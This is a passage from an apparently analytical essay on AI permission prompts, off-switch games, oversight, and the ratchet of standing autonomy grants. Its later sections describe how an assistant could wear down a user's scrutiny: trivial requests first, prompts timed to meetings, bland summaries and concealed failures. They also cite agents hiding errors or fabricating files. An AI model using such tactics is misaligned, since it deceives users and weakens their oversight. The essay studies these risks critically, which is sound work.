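Suppose she allows exactly those actions that are good for her. Then Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Letting her decide blocks the bad actions without blocking any good ones, so the robot has good reason to leave the off switch alone.

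Now suppose her decision has nothing to do with *U*, and she approves with a fixed probability *p*. Waiting is then worth *p* × E[*U*], which can't exceed the better of acting and switching off. If she is a perfect rubber stamp, *p* equals 1 and waiting produces the same outcome as acting. The robot gains nothing by asking, so even the slightest drawback to asking is enough to stop it. Deferring to a human benefits the robot only if the human's decisions carry information about whether the action is good.

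Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also looked at people between these extremes. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely approval becomes as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrides what the robot would have done by itself. The robot does better by waiting when it is uncertain enough, and the person's approvals follow the value of the action closely enough, to outweigh the harm from random overrides. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool as a case where these conditions aren't met, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

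The game uses a standard model of the person's mistakes, in which she errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves a harmless but pointless action half the time and almost never approves a disastrous one. This model overestimates Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Putting the measured catch rate directly into the game is more realistic.

Say an action is good with probability 0.95, in which case it is worth 1, and otherwise costs 10. Acting without asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45. A perfect reviewer would stop every bad action and allow every good one, for a value of 0.95, so asking gains 0.50. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions and refuses 1% of good ones changes the result by

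(0.05 × 10 × 0.136) − (0.95 × 1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06

Asking does more harm than good if the burden of the interruption on the user exceeds 6% of the value of a good action. The table extends the calculation to other reviewers. Its last column gives the range of confidence in which asking is better than both acting and doing nothing, assuming each question imposes a burden of 0.1.

| Bad actions caught | Good actions refused | Gain from asking at 95% confidence, before its cost | Confidence range in which asking is best |
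|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 10% to 99% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.39 | 70% to 99% |
| 13.6% | 1% | 0.06 | 91% to 92% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.02 | none |

Horvitz's rule had a broad middle range in which the assistant should ask. As the reviewer gets worse, that range narrows from both ends. Below it, the assistant should drop the action, because a bad one would probably get past the reviewer, and above it, the assistant should act without asking.

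An assistant that takes account of how rarely its user catches mistakes may not become more careful. It should be less confident in what it learned from the user's approvals, but it should also expect less from asking. Compare two assistants that were 80% confident in an action of this kind before receiving ten approvals. The one that assumes an 80% catch rate is now almost certain, and acts without asking. The one that assumes 13.6% is only 94% confident, but asking would gain it about 0.07, too little to justify the question, so it also acts without asking, and neither assistant tells the architect about the delivery date.

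If the better-informed assistant had started at 50% confidence, the ten approvals would have raised it to 80%, and its best choice would have been not to take the action. So recognising empty approvals makes an assistant cautious only when its remaining confidence is too low for what is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the general result that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too sure of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

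The calculation also leaves out anything the architect values about being asked, such as knowing what goes out in her name. Designers who care about that can penalize an unasked action in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit of their model: the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot can learn what she wants some other way, it may have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

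### What a request conveys to the user

In the off-switch game, the human always reviews the action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats this as a special case of a broader model in which the assistant chooses whether to act or ask, and the human might not review the action. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information that the human has about her own preferences and the assistant has about the action.

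In Tong's example, a warehouse robot could quickly fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see that. She puts the chance of a hidden hazard at 30%. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so her expected value is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840, or +49. The robot can predict that she would approve if asked, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it fetches the item without asking and the stack collapses.

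The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the request that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the retrieval. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval is above 100/840, about 12%. Tong advises designing the interface so that requests are credible, or so scarce that each one is informative. If an assistant asks about every folder it opens, its user can't learn anything about danger from the appearance of a prompt.

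This mathematical example makes the failure look starker than it need be, because Tong's robot can only act or ask, while a real assistant that knew of the hazard could drop the plan. Asking less often may also help less than the model suggests, since showing people fewer prompts didn't improve their decisions in Yan's experiment. They might have done better if they had understood that any action on their screen was already suspect, as Tong's arrangement requires.

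Even a fully attentive reviewer may be the wrong person to ask if she lacks the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has found code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely. The older code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. The newer code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

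In this example, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75, because the older code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The user would have refused it there if asked, since she couldn't rule out that it was the newer code, which would crash her computer.

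Giving the user more information doesn't reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues construct a variant in which telling her the full version number improves the expected result but makes the best assistant ask less often. So it would be a mistake to judge a clearer prompt by whether it leads to more questions. Their model also assumes that asking carries no penalty. They point out that Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the original game's main results depend on this assumption. This fits the arithmetic above, where a modest penalty was enough to make the assistant stop asking.

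### Learning from people who saw only part of what happened

Missing facts, such as the office schedule that the architect's prompts leave out, also distort what an assistant later learns from approvals. Lang and colleagues studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In their model, the evaluator sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and favours whatever looks best given that belief. Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for the evaluator's partial view, so it trains the assistant to look good to the evaluator.

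Their main example is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The assistant can run the CUDA installation in a way that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failed one. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training favours hiding errors, because a failed installation then looks like one the assistant never attempted.

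Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The trained assistant makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best possible assistant would, and she rates it higher as a result. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to keep her from underestimating its work. In their second example, the assistant prints a long installation log that the evaluator would rather not see, because without it she would assume the step had been skipped. An email assistant that padded every prompt with reassurances would be doing the same, and its reader would tire sooner. Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, an assistant that gets the best possible feedback from her without best serving her real interests must show at least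 one of the two faults.

One remedy is to model what the evaluator could see and interpret her feedback accordingly. This sometimes works, but it has a limit much like the one on separating *e* from *a*. If two outcomes look identical to her, an assistant can infer at most their average value from her feedback, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages. Her choices are therefore consistent with her wanting errors hidden, and even a perfect model of her beliefs can't rule that out. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, taking the evaluator's limited view into account produced the best behaviour in three. The team attributed one of the three to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous under their theory.

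Lang and Forré (2025) develop the remedy further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. People don't form beliefs about every detail of an event, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything she might see, vary in enough ways to cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but haven't tested this.

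In the architect's case, this would treat her approval as applying to the email she had in mind, with a date her office could meet. That is a better inference than "she likes earlier delivery dates". But it works only if she formed a belief about the email. If she clicked without reading, her approval reflects at most an impression that the assistant is usually right, and there is no mistaken belief about this email to correct for.

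Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model to search the assistant's whole record of actions for deception, rather than relying on the evaluator's limited view. A fixed verifier checks this monitor's accusations and penalizes the assistant for the valid ones. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, honesty is the only stable outcome if the penalty exceeds what the assistant can gain by misleading the evaluator. The result also holds with moderate errors by the verifier, under a stricter condition on the penalty. In tests on small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, and on honest success by 15.3% in searching for answers and 39.8% in online shopping. A monitor like this could reveal that an assistant had hidden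 an error from the architect, but not whether she would want the delivery date moved.

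## Why granted autonomy is seldom withdrawn

If the architect clicks through a permission prompt without reading it, the assistant sends one email. If she also ticks "don't ask again", it sends every later email of that kind too, including those it writes after her circumstances have changed. She can revoke the permission, but revoking it takes more effort than granting it, and this difference drives the autonomy ratchet. Granting it took a second and solved a problem she had at that moment. To revoke it, she has to remember it, suspect that it is causing trouble and find the right setting.

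### How a grant outlasts the reason for it

Designers often put the option to grant lasting permission inside the approval prompt. The user sees it when the assistant has interrupted her again, and accepting it ends this interruption and prevents later ones.

People choose differently when nothing is interrupting them. Salerno and colleagues point out that when participants in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the simulated day began, they chose "ask" for most of them. The instructions may partly explain this, since they compared the task to supervising a new assistant, and "ask" is also an easy way to put off a decision. But in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of practitioners said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time.

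Withdrawing a grant also brings back the prompts that the user wanted to escape, and some products make it harder than necessary. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most let users edit permissions later. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way to revoke access to a folder from within the app. New sessions started without the old permissions, but reopened sessions kept them. Tightening a setting didn't always restore the prompts either. The Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking when it was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and offered no way to approve in advance, so grants could not accumulate there.

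Researchers have given withdrawal even less attention. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems turn a user's answers into lasting policy with no way to undo it.

Once the prompts stop, the user also loses the information they gave about what the assistant was about to do. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found individual permission messages easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing them. Cursor reports that in its Auto-review mode, where a classifier checks the actions that need judgement, only about 7% of chats are interrupted even once. In the rest, users learn what the agent did only if they watch it or check afterwards.

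People react to mistakes they see. In the user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants became less willing to grant permissions when agents made mistakes. That should keep new grants roughly in line with how well an assistant performs. But mistakes are harder to see once the user has granted permission. If the assistant agrees to an impossible delivery date, the architect may hear about it weeks later from an angry client and never connect it with the permission she gave in March.

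A grant of autonomy stays in force until the user acts, so defaults have a lot of influence. Auto mode is now the default for many users of Claude Code, so someone can hold a broad grant without having asked for one and has to act to get the permission prompts back. Auto mode suspends any allow-rule (a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt) broad enough to run arbitrary code. But those rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who goes back to manual approval for more control may therefore find her old exemptions in force again.

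People also rearrange their work around a grant of autonomy. The self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and the agents have finished code ready for review by morning. Under manual approval, somebody would have to stay up to answer the prompts. The architect might likewise fill the half hour a day she used to spend on email with another project. If she then took back the grant, she would have to free up that half hour again.

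Finally, the user may lose the ability to do the work herself. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, yet still have to take over when it can't cope. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and add that supervisors also lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what is going on. After a year of automatic replies, the architect may be out of practice at negotiating dates and may not know what her office has promised to whom.

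There is less evidence for this last step. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, early findings on AI-assisted writing and developers' own accounts. They discuss the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise.

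There is better evidence that skill matters when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate each user's expertise at the task. Experts reached a verified success in 15% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices, after adjustment for the kind and value of the work. This suggests that a user whose skill had faded would find it harder to take over, though the study compared different people and doesn't show that using an agent causes anyone to lose skill.

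### A two-state model

A simple model shows how far a small difference between giving and withdrawing can go. Suppose that each user either holds a certain standing grant or doesn't. In each session, a user without the grant gives it with probability *g*, and a user who holds it withdraws it with probability *r*. If *p* is the share of users who hold the grant now, the share in the next session is

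*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

The share stops changing when as many users withdraw the grant as give it, so that *pr* equals (1 − *p*)*g*. Solving for *p* gives the long-run share:

*g* / (*g* + *r*)

If 2% of users who haven't granted an assistant autonomy do so in each session, and 0.2% of those who have granted it withdraw it, the share of users with a grant in place levels off at 0.02/0.022, or about 91%. If no one has granted autonomy at the start, the share reaches 45% after 31 sessions and 81% after 100. No more than 2% of users grant it in any session, so a designer who looked at one day's clicks would see little change.

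It's easy to arrive at a withdrawal rate as low as 0.2%. Suppose the assistant does something unwanted under the grant in 5% of sessions. The user notices one in five of those actions, and withdraws the grant after one in five of the ones she notices. The rate is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2%.

Suppose an update doubles how often the assistant does something unwanted, to 10% of sessions. The withdrawal rate doubles to 0.4%, but the long-run share of users holding the grant falls only from 91% to 83%. Most users might endorse the grant if they thought about it, so a high share could be fine, but it is a problem that the share hardly depends on whether the assistant still deserves the grant.

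| Grant rate per session | Withdrawal rate per session | Long-run share holding the grant | Average life of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 91% | 500 sessions |
| 1% | 0.2% | 83% | 500 sessions |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 100 sessions |
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 50 sessions |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the grant rate to the withdrawal rate. Halving both would slow the build-up but leave the long-run share unchanged. Halving the grant rate alone, perhaps by showing fewer irritating prompts, helps only a little when withdrawals are this rare. Raising the withdrawal rate helps more, and expiry dates or automatic resets could do that without anyone having to remember.

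The model covers one grant, but an assistant can ask for many. If it asked for a separate grant for each of twenty kinds of action, and the same two rates applied to each, a user would eventually have about 18 grants in force on average. She would have given each one separately, and might never have agreed to all 18 at once.

Real users vary more than those in the model. Some never give a standing grant, and others give one in their first session. The withdrawal rate probably falls as a grant gets older, because the user forgets it and builds routines around it. This would make the ratchet stronger. A public scandal could raise the rate for everyone at once. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues of becoming more cautious because of "horror stories" about agents.

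### How many users hold standing grants

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and change files. Among active users, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent because an interpreter can run whatever code the agent writes. So nearly all users with a rule had one that covers almost anything, and some may not have realised it, because a rule for Python looks like permission for a single tool.

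Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode without prompts.

These figures show that standing grants are common, but they are weak evidence of how long grants last. The 62% includes anyone who has ever skipped the prompts, even someone who restored them the next day. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, but that is a net figure. It would be the same if nobody deleted a rule or if many people did and even more wrote new ones. Changes in who uses the product could also affect it.

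### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

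In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. A more experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of attention than answering repeated approval prompts. On this view, people give an assistant more autonomy because its performance has justified it, and they leave that autonomy in place because it is still justified.

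On the hardest tasks that Anthropic's own staff gave Claude Code, the success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions and a novice's about 5, and experts also succeeded more often. The people who delegate most per prompt therefore seem to understand the work, though the study didn't measure whether they had switched off approvals. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, which allowed several answers, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the finished result, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

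The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it first appears. In a classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help. If those proportions hold at every level of experience, interruptions to correct Claude or give it context rose only from about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded from the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

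Interruptions also partly replace refusals. Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of permission prompts in Claude Code. If refusals are independent, a user who refuses at that rate will do so at least once in 14% of turns with five prompts. After she switches to auto-approval, she can stop the agent in the middle of its work only by interrupting it. Her interruptions could therefore rise from 5% to 9% of turns even if she stops the agent less often overall. Anthropic plots interruptions and auto-approvals as separate curves, which don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

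Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also started everyone on manual approval, so users could only move toward more independence. The company treats fewer interventions among its own staff as a sign of progress, but more interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both could be true, but then the number of interventions alone can't measure how well people are supervising.

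The users with the most experience are also unusual. The study, published on 18 February 2026, included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the beginning. Some of the difference between 20% and 40% could therefore come from lighter users dropping out of the comparison rather than from people changing their habits.

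Even if every user followed the published curve, we couldn't work out from it how often they withdraw autonomy. If 20% of users auto-approve at the start and nobody ever stops, which would be a perfect ratchet, a grant rate of 0.041% per session (about one in 2,400) brings the share to 40% after 700 more sessions. From the same start, a grant rate of 0.42% and a withdrawal rate of 0.58% bring it to 42%, even though the average grant lasts only 172 sessions. With the rates used earlier, 2% for grants and 0.2% for withdrawals, the share would reach 91%. Anthropic found less than half of that, so the ratchet for this mode must be slower than in the example, weaker, or confined to some users.

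Interruptions don't show which explanation is right, because interrupting the agent leaves the grant in place. Both explanations may also be true. An assistant may earn a grant fairly and keep it after a faulty update, or after the user moves to work where mistakes do more harm. A better test would track the same users' rate of auto-approval before and after an assistant got noticeably worse. The rate should fall about as readily as it rose if trust follows performance, but barely change if the ratchet is the stronger effect.

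Anthropic saw one measure of autonomy decline. The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. Anthropic suggests that these changes explain the decline. If so, the decline doesn't show that users withdrew autonomy.

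The argument for monitoring is strongest in programming, as Anthropic acknowledges, because programmers can test and compare code before they release it. An email usually reaches its reader before anyone can stop it. If the architect switches from approving drafts to monitoring the "sent" folder, she can only apologise for a wrong date after the email has gone out.

### Phone permissions and employee accounts

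Phone users have long had a similar problem with app permissions. In *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) gave Android users a permission manager that let them switch off each app's access to data such as their location. After a week, participants began receiving messages, like the one in the paper's title, about how often their apps had collected such data. 95% then reassessed their permissions, and 58% restricted some of them further. Participants had already had the controls for a week, so the new information seems to have prompted these changes.

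This supports the idea that grants last partly because people don't see their effects. But the field study was small, and its messages drew attention to permissions, so we can't infer from it how often people revoke access without a reminder. Revoking a permission is also easier when the app still works without it. A weather app can work without exact location if the user types in a town, but if the architect revokes her assistant's permission to send email, she has to send her emails herself.

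Security specialists call the build-up of an employee's access rights *privilege creep*. An employee who moves from sales to finance can't do the new job without access to the accounts, so she asks for it and gets it. Her old access to the customer database doesn't hold anyone up, so nobody asks for its removal. After several moves, she can open far more than her current job requires. As in the model, someone requests each grant, but usually nobody requests a withdrawal.

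Many organisations respond with periodic access reviews, in which a manager goes through a list of who can open what. A manager who has two hundred entries to review and doesn't know what many of them are for may approve them all, as users do with uninformative prompts. But the company still has a list and somebody responsible for it. The architect has neither, unless her assistant provides a page showing every grant in force. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees wanted such a page, and 56.1% of those who answered the survey's permission questions wanted finer control over what agents can do or reach.

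These comparisons make it plausible that people rarely withdraw autonomy from AI agents, but they don't supply a value for *r*. Unlike apps and employee accounts, an assistant makes visible mistakes, which may prompt users to withdraw a grant sooner, but it also takes over work that they would have to resume, which may make them tolerate more mistakes.

### No one has counted withdrawals

No published study appears to have followed individual users of AI agents and counted how often they withdraw a standing grant of autonomy. So although the mechanism that makes these grants last is well supported, its strength is still unknown.

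The nearest substitute is the history of configuration files, which hold settings and instructions for coding agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 such files. Developers had saved 58.5% of them only once and 74% no more than twice, whereas files that control automated testing and release had a median of seven saved versions. That fits the idea that people set up an agent and leave it alone. But *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found more upkeep in its sample of 100 instruction files. Only 24 had a single saved version, while 31 had between 11 and 20. Those 24 files stayed the same even though developers continued to change the code in every one of the projects.

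Neither result provides much evidence about permissions. Most of these files cover how an agent should work, such as how to name things or run the tests, and only 31 of the 6,145 contained explicit permissions. A developer can also revise a file ten times and make it more permissive each time. A "don't ask again" choice may never appear in a shared project, because products can store it in the user's private settings.

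Researchers could still learn from the files that do contain grants. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some of these files record which actions an agent may take autonomously, and that some developers also publish their personal settings. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) provides configuration files with their creation dates and the number of times developers changed them. A researcher could compare successive versions of a file to date each new permission and each deletion, at least for developers who work in public. The makers of assistants could do this more completely. Anthropic can already relate auto-approval to an account's number of sessions, so it could also report how many accounts return to manual approval, how soon, and whether they do so after something has gone wrong.

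## How rewarding acceptance can reward changing the user

Repeated prompts make users less attentive, and forgotten grants of autonomy stay in force, whether or not the assistant is rewarded for either. If training rewards an assistant when users accept its proposals, it earns more reward from users who read less, because they accept more. Training can then strengthen whatever made them read less, even if the developers don't want this and the assistant has no concept of the users' attention.

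### A formula that holds the user fixed

Cursor's training method for Tab is a *policy gradient*, and Jain gives the standard formula for the direction in which to adjust the model:

∇*J* = E[∇log π(*a* | *s*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)]

*J* is the average reward, *s* is a situation, such as the current state of a programmer's code, and *a* is the model's action in that situation. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes that action, and *R* is the reward that follows. E is the average over situations drawn from a distribution *P*(*s*). *P*(*s*) does not depend on π, which amounts to assuming that the model will meet the same mix of situations whatever it does.

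That is close to true if every response comes from a different person. When the same people keep coming back, their habits are part of the situation, and the assistant has helped to form them. Let *d*(*s*) be the share of encounters that take place in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) the average reward there. The overall average is the sum of *d*(*s*) × *V*(*s*), and a small adjustment to the assistant changes it by

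Σ *d*(*s*) × (change in *V*(*s*)) + Σ (change in *d*(*s*)) × *V*(*s*)

The first sum is the gain from responding better to the situations that come up, and the second is the gain from meeting more favourable situations. Suppose a user accepts 30% of requests when attentive and 60% when inattentive. If the user goes from always being attentive to being inattentive in half of the encounters, acceptance rises from 30% to 45%, even though the requests are no better.

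Jain's formula contains only the first sum. An update that follows it exactly gives a suggestion no credit for what the user accepts later, so it doesn't reward changing the user. But a developer reintroduces the second sum by training on a user's total acceptances over a week, or by keeping whichever version of the assistant has the higher acceptance rate after a month. Either way, behaviour that preceded high scores becomes more common, including behaviour that raised the scores by making users less careful.

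### Ten requests

Suppose the assistant can make ten requests to the architect, and its score is the number of large requests she accepts. Small requests, such as correcting a typo, don't count, perhaps because they were inflating the score. If the assistant makes ten large requests and she accepts each with probability 0.3, it scores 3.0 on average.

It could also start with four trivial requests. These score nothing, but they get her used to approving, and her acceptance of large requests rises to 0.6. The remaining six requests, all large, then score 3.6. If she still truly endorses 0.3 of large initiatives, the number of endorsed actions falls from 3.0 to 1.8. By the earlier formula, her reflex rate has risen from 0 to 43%, since 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.7 is about 0.6.

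The same numbers can also result from a good outcome. Perhaps the architect would have endorsed 60% of the large initiatives from the beginning, but at first she refused half of those because she didn't know the assistant yet. She then learned something true about it from four easy successes, and she ends up with more of what she wants.

| Plan | Accepted large initiatives | Endorsed, if she endorses 30% | Endorsed, if she endorsed 60% all along |
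|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large requests | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Four trivial requests, then six large ones | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The score is 3.6 in both cases, so a learner that sees only the score can't distinguish earned trust from worn-down attention.

The learner finds the second plan only if it counts rewards far enough ahead. A learner that counts only the immediate response compares 0.3 for a large request with 0 for a trivial one, and makes ten large requests. A learner that adds up all ten responses chooses the second plan. Many learners fall in between and multiply each later reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. In this example, such a learner switches to the second plan when the factor reaches about 0.92.

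More generally, *k* trivial requests out of *N* pay off if they raise acceptance from *p* to some *q* for which

(*N* − *k*) × *q* > *N* × *p*

If four of ten requests are trivial, acceptance of the other six has to rise from 30% to more than 50% to make up for the initial sacrifice. With a hundred requests, four of them trivial, it only has to exceed 31.25%, provided the change lasts. The longer the assistant works with someone, the less that person has to change to make the sacrifice worthwhile.

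### Which learners exploit the change

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be desirable. A good collision warning changes the data it later receives, because drivers who heed it don't crash. It is a problem when a learner can raise its score through a shift that its designers didn't want it to use. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they built two very simple tests to find out when it stays hidden.

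In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, both averaging zero, and loses points for squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest prediction produces an average total error of 2 per round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for that one number reduces it to about 1.25.

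The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next move, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximise only their current reward. An agent therefore passed only if it defected, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve the next situation. The four trivial requests to the architect have the same structure.

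Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Failures became common when the team added an outer loop, a process that selects or adjusts the learners. In *population-based training*, many learners train side by side, and the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth at set intervals. Each learner was still trained to maximise only its immediate reward, but with large populations and short intervals, many gave up immediate reward for future reward. Another outer loop adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over an interval. It also caused failures, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

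Population-based training caused failures even when it compared the learners after every step, so counting reward over a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it tends to be in a better situation, and the benefit is attributed to its present behaviour when current rewards are compared. They found some support for this in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, but only when the team gave it a bad memory of defecting and fixed the starting situation. Without that setup, it always passed.

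The team also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user. They built the simulation so that showing someone an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. When population-based training selected recommenders for accuracy, they became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. These recommenders caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The simulation shows that a selection step can increase the change in users while the measure of success stays the same, but it can't show how large the effect would be with real readers.

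### Ways to make the next approval easier

An assistant could raise later acceptance by making small requests before large ones. The architect gets used to clicking approve while nothing is at stake, and a run of good results gives her a reason to trust the next request.

The timing of prompts can also raise the approval rate. If prompts arrive while the user is in a meeting, she is more likely to approve a draft without opening it. That exploits a lapse she would have had anyway, but if it happens every week, she may form the habit of answering prompts without reading them, in which case the assistant has changed her.

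A summary can have the same effect. "Confirmed the schedule with the client" takes a second to read and raises no questions, whereas "Moved delivery from 21 March to 14 March" would make her check the calendar. After a month of reassuring summaries, she may stop opening the emails they summarize.

Finally, an assistant can leave failures out of its reports. People become warier after seeing mistakes, so hiding one helps the assistant get later approvals as well as the current one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that met obstacles hid their failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for the ones they couldn't reach. They add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could use that prediction to choose its plans, explanations or timing.

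Good timing, a smooth summary and a concealed failure all make the current request more acceptable, so even a learner that ignores future rewards can learn to use them. Making small requests before large ones is the only tactic that requires giving up reward now for more later. Training the learner to consider only near-term rewards therefore removes the reason to start small, but still rewards the other tactics.

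### A robot that takes the bottles first

Roboticists have built a planner that orders its tasks this way and tested it with people. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm and a person cleared a table that held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves. The team earned 1 point for each bottle the robot moved successfully, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost nothing for a dropped bottle, 4 points for a dropped can and 9 for a broken glass. The team earned nothing for objects the person moved.

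The planner can't observe trust, so it estimates trust from what has happened so far, on a scale from 1 to 7. To find out how trust changes and affects behaviour, Chen and colleagues first collected choices and trust ratings from 76 people online. In the resulting model, the probability that a person lets the robot continue is

*S*(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure)

where *b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust, and *S*(*x*) is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Someone who gives the robot an even chance would let it take a bottle 62% of the time but the glass only 5% of the time. If that belief rises to 0.9, they let it take the glass 86% of the time.

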